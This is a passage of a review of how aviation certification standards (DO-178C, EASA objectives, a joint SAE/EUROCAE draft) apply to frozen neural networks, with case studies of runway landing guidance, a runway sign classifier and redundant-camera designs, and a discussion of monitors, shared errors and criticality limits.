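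A developer can make the list of failures complete by describing them more broadly. The network outputs a distance and an angle, or nothing, so every possible failure is a wrong distance, a wrong angle, a missing output or some combination of these. Paul and colleagues also broaden the list by counting any network behavior that could cause a failure at a higher level. Pai's limits on false and missing alerts are similarly broad because they apply whatever the cause.

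But a broad description makes the second premise harder to satisfy. If the failure condition is "wrong angle when the image is tilted", the developer can add tilted images to the training data. If it is "wrong angle for any reason", the developer needs a defense that works whatever the reason. The developer therefore has to choose between specific conditions, which may miss some failures, and general ones, which are hard to mitigate.

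### Can other equipment catch the errors?

The component cannot provide a general defense by itself. When a valid image leads to a wrong answer, the filter has no reason to block it, and nothing else in the component has the information needed to detect the error. In 2023 the second premise relied only on requirements for the component. Paul and colleagues found that this was not enough at level A, so they extended the premise to cover requirements on downstream equipment.

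Paul and colleagues give the example of a component requirement that the training data include all known, non-adversarial variations that can affect the output. Meeting this requirement should make errors less common, but it does not ensure that the trained network handles each known variation correctly, and it does not address unknown ones. The proof requires mitigation that makes the impact acceptable, and better training data alone may not do that. They leave the quality of this requirement outside the scope of their study.

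Their downstream requirement is an alarm. The flight management system must announce a failure when all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The most natural reading is that each estimate differs from both of the others. Suppose the aircraft is 5 m to the right of the centerline, and the flight management system follows any two estimates that agree:

| Nose camera | Left wing | Right wing | Alarm | Result |
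|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 5 m | 0 m | None | Correct steering |
| 5 m | 0 m | 0 m | None | No correction, so the aircraft stays off center |
| 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | None | No correction, so the aircraft stays off center |
| 5 m | 0 m | −4 m | After ten cycles | No two estimates to follow |

If "disagree" instead means that the three estimates are not all the same, the alarm would sound in every case except the third, because comparing the networks cannot reveal an error that all three share.

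Such errors are plausible because the cameras view the same runway at the same moment and in the same light. None of the five models had a night error below 15.7, so darkness could easily affect three networks at once. These figures don't show whether the networks would be wrong in the same direction. To find out, a developer would need simultaneous images from all three cameras and a count of how often two or three networks make matching errors, but the data set has images from only one camera.

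Even a small proportion of shared errors would matter. Suppose each of the three networks makes a dangerous error on one landing in 1,000. If the errors are independent, all three fail together on one landing in a billion, which matches the limit for catastrophic failures in Durand and colleagues' hazard analysis. If one error in a hundred comes from a condition that causes all three to err, they fail together on about one landing in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the limit.

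Under the Overarching Properties, a complete safety assessment of the steering system would have to address shared errors. Holloway's definition of a safety assessment includes an evaluation of common modes, in which one cause affects several supposedly separate items. Paul and colleagues call their redundant cameras a "simple notional example" and note that there are other ways to catch a wrong output.

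The design already allows the flight management system to combine the networks' outputs with information from other sensors. A position sensor that does not use images would probably be a better check than a third camera, because darkness would not affect it in the same way. The FAA asks why a backup of this kind should not be the primary system if it can guarantee safe performance.

The alarm also takes time. An aircraft moving at 30 m/s and pointing 2° away from the centerline drifts about 1 m sideways every second. Paul and colleagues do not specify the length of a cycle. The aircraft would drift about 1 m before the alarm sounds if a cycle lasts a tenth of a second, and about 10 m if it lasts one second, the interval between the simulator's images. The count would also restart if the two estimates happened to agree for a single cycle.

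After the alarm, a pilot or another system has to steer the aircraft. The requirement specifies only an announcement, which helps if a pilot is ready to take over. In the unsupervised version, the flight management system would need another source of guidance. Without one, the alarm would replace incorrect steering with no steering, and the safety assessment rates both as catastrophic.

### What the GE engineers leave open

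*From Skepticism to Understanding*, a paper on the Overarching Properties, lists the belief that they are too abstract to be practical among five common misconceptions. The GE work offers some support for *From Skepticism to Understanding* on this point, because constructing the argument changed the design. Paul and colleagues added the redundant cameras and the alarm when they realized that a single component could not detect its own wrong answers. But they did not produce the evidence that a level A application would need, and they say that they cannot yet rigorously validate the arguments. They want to try the approach on more systems to find gaps in the premises, and they list five questions for further research:

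- How can developers define abnormal data for complex inputs, so that the filter knows what to block?
- How can they measure a model's probability of failure, as they do for a conventional sensor, and write requirements to match?
- Can the arguments make use of explanations of the model's design?
- How can developers test efficiently whether their data represent complex operating conditions?
- How can equipment reliably detect a model's failures during operation?

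Whether the argument can work at level A will depend largely on the answers to the second and fifth questions, which concern how many errors the other equipment must catch and whether it can catch them. The third question is closest to what Innocuity literally requires. If explanations let engineers identify an unrequired part of a network, they could judge whether that part was harmful, instead of relying on a list of everything the whole component might do wrong.

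## Where have assessors found the objectives achievable?

Assessors have found the objectives achievable at level D, where DO-178C requires very little about unintended function. Their results are weaker at more critical levels. At level C, one team met most of the objectives directly but relied on a second network in place of the objectives that would reveal unintended function. The GE engineers called their argument viable at level D and left much of the evidence for level A to future research. Most of these assessors had built the system they assessed, and none of their findings was an approval.

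### Systems that keep adapting

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) reports a two-part study that the FAA sponsored before any of the current guidance existed. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center surveyed the technology, and engineers at Honeywell then compared it with DO-178B and DO-178C. The study covered systems that change their behavior in operation through feedback, such as a flight controller that adjusts itself after damage. The frozen models in today's guidance do not change in operation, so only some of the findings apply to them.

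Wilkinson and colleagues started from the principle that engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behavior before it enters service. A system that learns in flight may break this principle, because it can come to behave in ways the testers never examined. They concluded that it is "extremely difficult" to determine how far the existing software process applies to adaptive systems in general, but possible for a specific system. Honeywell's engineers therefore worked out how adaptation affects each DO-178C objective for one example controller, and proposed further objectives for the system as a whole.

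EASA and the joint committee later avoided this problem by excluding models that keep learning, but developers still have to find out what a frozen model does.

### Level D, where the hardest objectives drop out

Dmitriev and colleagues reached their conclusion about level D by treating training as part of system design, so the software engineers receive a finished network and use it as their low-level requirements. This is reasonable because a network is a series of simple calculations that a programmer can code directly. It also has a precedent in DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development, which allows engineers to write code from a design model. The written requirements for the network then serve as both system requirements and high-level software requirements.

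Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so under this arrangement nobody has to trace or review the weights. Objectives that compare the high-level requirements with the system requirements are met automatically, because the two are the same text. The developer still has to test the program against that text under normal and abnormal conditions, check that the tests cover every requirement, and show that the program works on its target computer. Dmitriev and colleagues found that ordinary methods were enough for these tasks. They reached the same conclusion for the hardware standard, DO-254, and the system standard, ARP4754A.

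The reasoning is sound, but it is weak evidence about unintended behavior, because the network complies with level D largely through that level's exemption from structural coverage. The fuel-caution network would also comply, because its four original tests cover both requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge that where structural coverage is required, developers would need additional activities to detect unintended functionality.

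Conventional software at level D can also contain an unintended branch. No objective requires anyone to look for it, but a colleague reading the code might notice it.

*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), from IIIT Hyderabad, builds on this analysis. It aims to automate much of the checking and express the result as a score. Its example is a detector that identifies military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. Reviewers and automated tests score the activities in development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management. A weighted sum gives a total out of 100, which maps to one of five confidence levels, from "insufficient" below 60 to "optimal" at 90 or above.

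A sum lets good results compensate for bad ones. If the four processes had equal weight and scored 95, 95, 95 and 40, the total would be 81, or "strong assurance", even if the 40 were for verification. Under DO-178C, a developer cannot make up for a failed objective by doing well on another.

Sridhar and colleagues found that their detector performed worse with image noise and changing conditions, that some of the data lacked details of lighting and weather, and that users had trouble interpreting the detector's decisions when a scene changed quickly. Their automated tests cover performance, robustness and data quality but not adversarial cases, and none is aimed at behavior that no requirement calls for.

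### A landing system in flight

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a much fuller trial. Balduzzi and colleagues worked at Daedalean, which built the system and had developed the W-shaped process with EASA. The FAA sponsored and took part in the project, but the report has a notice at the front that it is not FAA policy.

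The system uses one network to find the runway in a camera image and a second to process a crop of 128 by 128 pixels around the runway. The second network outputs six numbers that describe the runway's shape in the image. Conventional software uses these numbers and the runway's width from a database to calculate the aircraft's position.

This division makes the network easier to check. The system can overlay the camera image with the runway edges that correspond to the six numbers. If the lines match the runway and the database is correct, the calculated position will be right, so an engineer or pilot can judge individual outputs without understanding the weights.

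In the safety analysis, the guidance function's level depends on the system's role. Wrong guidance without a warning is a major failure if the system only advises a pilot, so the function is level C. The function becomes level A if the aircraft lands itself, because the same error could make it hit the ground.

On March 31, 2021, a Cessna 182 made eighteen test approaches in Florida, with two FAA members invited aboard as observers.

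| Runway | Approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10, well represented in the training data | 4 | Good guidance, with brief losses of the runway during deliberately sharp maneuvers |
| Vero Beach 12L, new to the networks | 4 | Good guidance on two; none on the other two, where the system also detected a parallel runway |
| Vero Beach 12R, new to the networks | 3 | Good guidance, despite severe glare on the first approaches of the flight |
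| Sebastian 23, with little training data | 7 | Guidance began closer to the runway as the light faded |

AVweb (2022), which carried the announcement of the report's release, described the results as robust performance on familiar and unfamiliar runways. That is fair for five of the seven approaches to new runways. But the FAA pilots said that in the evening the system failed to detect a runway they could see. It also did not engage on the final landing in low light, which was outside its intended operating conditions. Even after eighteen perfect approaches, the true failure rate could have been as high as 15%, at 95% confidence, so the flights could show only that the idea works.

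The clearest unintended behavior occurred between airports, when the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. The intended operating limits rule out mistaking a taxiway, an access road or a closed runway for an active one, but they don't list rivers. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the runway database to confine such mistakes to objects near a real runway.

The detector for unfamiliar inputs might also have rejected the river, but the engineers had turned it off because it was unfinished. In later tests it clearly separated runway images from false detections made in flight, although the team already knew about those mistakes.

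### Looking for what the landing network relied on

Balduzzi and colleagues carried out the most direct search for unintended behavior, on the ground. They blurred parts of the images and measured how much the position errors grew. In nearly all cases, blurring the runway increased the errors more than blurring the background did, as would be expected if the network relies on the runway.

Balduzzi and colleagues marked the exceptions for further study, including part of the period from 58 to 38 seconds before the threshold on one Florida approach. On an approach to Buochs, in Switzerland, the network relied less on the runway's corners and more on the surroundings as the aircraft came closer. This could be harmless, since the corners may leave the picture, or a dependence like the earlier detector's reliance on approach lights. They say such techniques can provide evidence, but not certainty,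 that a network uses the right features.

They also acknowledge that their data were incomplete. When they divided the aircraft's possible positions into 1,000 boxes, their training and validation images fell into about 700 of them. Many of the empty boxes represent positions that are dangerous to fly. They also needed more images of bad weather, desert surroundings and runways wider than 50 m.

Their example of a performance guarantee has further gaps. It assumes a test set of a million images, which they did not have, and uses errors measured on the validation set. They also left out one runway because the network's errors there were consistently biased. They disclose these choices and present the numbers as an illustration, but a real applicant would have to explain that bias or exclude the runway from operations.

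Collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, followed by six weeks of labeling by twenty people, but the images would come from only about 1,900 independent approaches. The system works from about 2 to 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, a distance that takes 87 seconds to fly at 70 knots and produces about 525 images. If the system failed on none of the 1,900 approaches, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 1.6 in 1,000 approaches. That is sixteen times the limit of 1 in 10,000 that Durand and colleagues set for their level C detector.

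One goal of the project was to verify that the W-shaped process can satisfy the intent of the FAA's certification and development processes. Balduzzi and colleagues report that they applied the process and obtained evidence of generalization, along with explanations for the shortcomings they saw, but their list of outcomes does not include a finding that the process satisfies the FAA's intent. They also say in the introduction that the report has a concluding chapter, but the published version does not.

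The team also did not carry out the whole process to certification standards. The flight software was an experimental version, not written to meet DO-178C, and it ran on a commercial graphics processor. The project is good evidence that engineers can carry out the W-shaped process on a real vision system, but it does not show whether an authority would accept the results.

### Level C with two networks

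In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) tried to reach level C with their own system, which reads airport signs and can warn the crew or brake automatically if a taxiing aircraft is about to pass a holding position without permission. An earlier version only displayed the signs to the pilot and was level D.

The new version runs two networks at once. They have different structures, and different people built them with different programming tools. Each learned from images made with a different flight simulator. A conventional monitor passes on a result only if both networks report the same sign in roughly the same place. Designers of conventional systems also use this technique, which lets them assign each channel a lower level than the system. Dmitriev and colleagues assign each network level D and the system level C.

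They then examined 23 objectives that level C adds to level D. They counted fourteen as met directly and four as covered by testing the model instead of the executable program. They justified the other five by the use of two networks and a monitor. In their detailed table, however, they justify only four this way and leave the fifth, on how parts of the program interact, to ordinary analysis. The four are:

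- passing derived low-level requirements to the safety engineers;
- tracing low-level requirements to high-level requirements;
- covering the low-level requirements with tests;
- covering every statement of the code with tests.

These are DO-178C's main steps for exposing unintended function. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore did not find a way to look for unintended behavior in either network. Instead, they argued that two very different networks are unlikely to misbehave in the same way at the same time.

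### How much the second network protects

The argument depends partly on how closely the networks must agree. The monitor divides the area shared by the two predicted boxes by the total area they cover, and accepts any result of at least 0.32. For two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by a fraction s of its width, the result is

(1 − s) / (1 + s).

This equals 0.32 when s is about 0.52, so the monitor accepts boxes offset by about half their width. Dmitriev and colleagues chose the threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, rather than working out how much error would be safe. A loose limit may be acceptable here, because a warning depends more on which sign the networks detect than on the sign's exact position.

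The monitor also protects much better against false warnings than against missing ones. Suppose the two networks make errors independently and each misses one sign in 100. The monitor blocks the output when either network misses the sign, so the system misses about two in 100. If each network also reports a nonexistent sign once in 100 images, both will do so together only once in 10,000. This suits automatic braking, where a false alarm could stop an aircraft unexpectedly, but it is poorly suited to detecting an aircraft that is about to enter a runway. The monitor marks blocked outputs as invalid, but this helps only if a pilot or another system responds.

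It is also uncertain whether the two networks fail independently. Both data sets had to meet the same requirements, which specify three US airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and distances of 10 to 16 m. Any condition missing from that list, such as night, is likely to be missing from both data sets, and both networks could fail in it. Using two simulators makes other shared failures less likely, such as those caused by a quirk in how one simulator draws signs. Dmitriev and colleagues report how closely the boxes agreed, but not how often both networks made the same mistake, which is needed to judge independence.

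Their most reusable contribution may be a tool that links each image to the data requirements it meets. For a set of 552 images, it counts 228 in fair weather, 108 in rain, 96 in fog and 48 in snow. These add up to 480, so 72 images apparently have no weather label. From these counts, a reviewer can find this gap and see that there are too few snow images to support a strong claim about performance in snow.

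Durand and colleagues approached level C differently, by narrowing the task. They train their runway detector on every runway where it will be used and call the result healthy overfitting, whereas Daedalean wanted a network that could handle runways it had never seen. The narrower design avoids one source of surprises, but it may lead the network to recognize a runway by surroundings that could later change, such as a nearby hangar.

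### EASA's use cases

EASA tried its objectives on sixteen use cases, collected in an annex to the 2024 concept paper. They include visual landing guidance, automatic taxiing, prediction of climb and descent rates for air traffic control, corrosion inspection, and detection of debris on runways. EASA presents them as a way to verify that the objectives are achieved, but says that the guidelines "have been partially applied".

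The sixteen examples vary greatly in detail, from 26 pages on trajectory prediction to two pages shared by eight others. A partial trial can show that an objective makes sense for a certain kind of system. It is less informative about the final checks that EASA relies on for confidence about unintended behavior, because those checks test whether all the earlier work is complete.

Companies that build such systems helped with some of the examples. The landing system is Daedalean's, and the taxiing example comes from a partnership with Boeing.

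### Who made the judgments

The table shows the same pattern in the other assessments of frozen models.

| Assessors | System | Level | Did they build it? | How they dealt with unintended behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dmitriev and colleagues | Frozen networks in general | D | No, a study of the standards | Relied on the absence of the relevant objectives at level D |
| Balduzzi and colleagues | Landing guidance | C as a pilot aid | Yes | Examined what the network relied on, with some results left to investigate |
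| Dmitriev and colleagues | Airport sign reader | C | Yes | Compared two networks during operation |
| Durand and colleagues | Runway detector | C | Yes | Trained on all the runways in its intended operations |
| Sridhar and colleagues | Vehicle detector | D | Yes | Had no check aimed at it |

Builders have an advantage as assessors because they know where a system is weak. Balduzzi and colleagues reported the river, the incomplete data and the biased runway themselves. But builders also decide what to leave out. An independent assessor might have insisted on keeping that runway in the calculation, or on flying with the detector for unfamiliar inputs switched on.

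A builder's favorable verdict is therefore best read as showing that a method is workable. A builder's report that an objective cannot be met is stronger evidence, because builders have good reason to want to meet the objectives. Dmitriev and colleagues reported in both of their studies that the objectives for traceability and meaningful code coverage could not be met.

### How critical a learned function may be

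EASA limits the criticality of the learned components it will accept at first. The limits use three scales. Aircraft systems use levels A to E. Ground-based air traffic systems use either an assurance level (AL), from 1 to 5, or a software assurance level (SWAL), from 1 to 4. On both ground scales, 1 is the most demanding. EASA matches the three scales to one another in its list of objectives. The table shows the matched scales with EASA's 2024 limits and those in the 2025 joint draft from SAE and EUROCAE.

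| Aircraft level | Air traffic equivalents | EASA, supervised learning | EASA, unsupervised learning | Joint draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AL 1, SWAL 1 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| B | AL 2 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| C | AL 3, SWAL 2 | Accepted on aircraft, excluded in air traffic systems | Excluded | Accepted |
| None | AL 4, SWAL 3 | Accepted | Excluded | Accepted |
| D | AL 5, SWAL 4 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

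In the third row, EASA treats level C, AL 3 and SWAL 2 as equivalent, yet accepts a learned component at level C on an aircraft and excludes one at AL 3 or SWAL 2 on the ground. It states this limit twice without explaining the difference. The joint draft treats all three alike, so a supplier could follow it for an air traffic system at AL 3 that EASA's 2024 policy excludes. EASA has since proposed new specifications and a third issue of the concept paper, so a supplier would need to check those before relying on either limit.

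The limit is lower for unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabeled data, because the methods for meeting the objectives are less mature. EASA gives the example of generalization bounds, which are usually too loose even for large supervised models.

The limits depend on the possible effects of a failure, not on how much the system does by itself. EASA notes that a system that only assists a person could still be safety-critical. A highly automated function could be acceptable if its failures had minor effects. Under these limits, EASA could consider Daedalean's landing system as a pilot aid but not as an autopilot. It could consider the sign reader as a warning system but not as the basis for autonomous taxiing, which Dmitriev and colleagues place at level A or B.

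For now, EASA also prohibits any reduction in the assurance level of items inside a machine learning constituent. Such a reduction was central to the level C argument of Dmitriev and colleagues, who assigned each network level D because a different network was checking it. Under EASA's policy, an applicant with the same design would have to assure both networks at level C. This caution suits the evidence, because nobody has yet shown how often two such networks make the same mistake. EASA intends to revisit the restriction as it gains experience.

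### When an applicant cannot meet every objective

Safety risk mitigation, EASA's fourth building block, is for applicants who only partly meet the learning assurance and explainability objectives. Under objective SRM-01, the applicant decides whether the evidence is sufficient or the system needs an additional layer of protection. The applicant considers how fully it has met the objectives, any in-service experience, the degree of automation and the criticality of the function. Under SRM-02, the applicant provides any protection needed.

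EASA suggests monitoring the learned component's output and, if something is wrong, shutting the component down and switching to a conventional backup. It may also be enough to let the user turn the function off, so that wrong outputs do not distract them. The safety assessment covers these protections and may require them to be independent of the learned component. Applicants cannot use them to make up for gaps in the safety assessment or in the work on security and ethics.

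EASA describes the purpose as minimizing the probability that the component produces "unintended or unexplainable outputs". A monitor is meant to stop such outputs from causing harm, but the network still produces them just as often. The monitor also has to detect them, and for many learned functions no simple rule can do so.

A suitable check can be hard to find. The landing system is meant partly to help pilots land when GPS is jammed or unavailable, so a monitor that compares the calculated position with GPS, and withdraws the guidance if they disagree, would not work in those conditions. In the advisory version, the pilot can check the guidance by looking at the runway. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the autonomous version needs an independent monitor, because undetected wrong guidance could be catastrophic.

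EASA asks for protection "commensurate with the residual risk/unknown" but gives no method for measuring the unknown part. An applicant who has found a specific weakness, such as poor performance at night, can design a response and test it. For behavior that nobody has discovered, the applicant can only limit what the component can do.

SRM-01 and SRM-02 allow part of what Dmitriev and colleagues did at level C. An applicant could propose a monitor to address gaps in learning assurance or explainability, although a second learned network is not the conventional backup that EASA suggests. The applicant could not also use the monitor to lower the level of the monitored networks.
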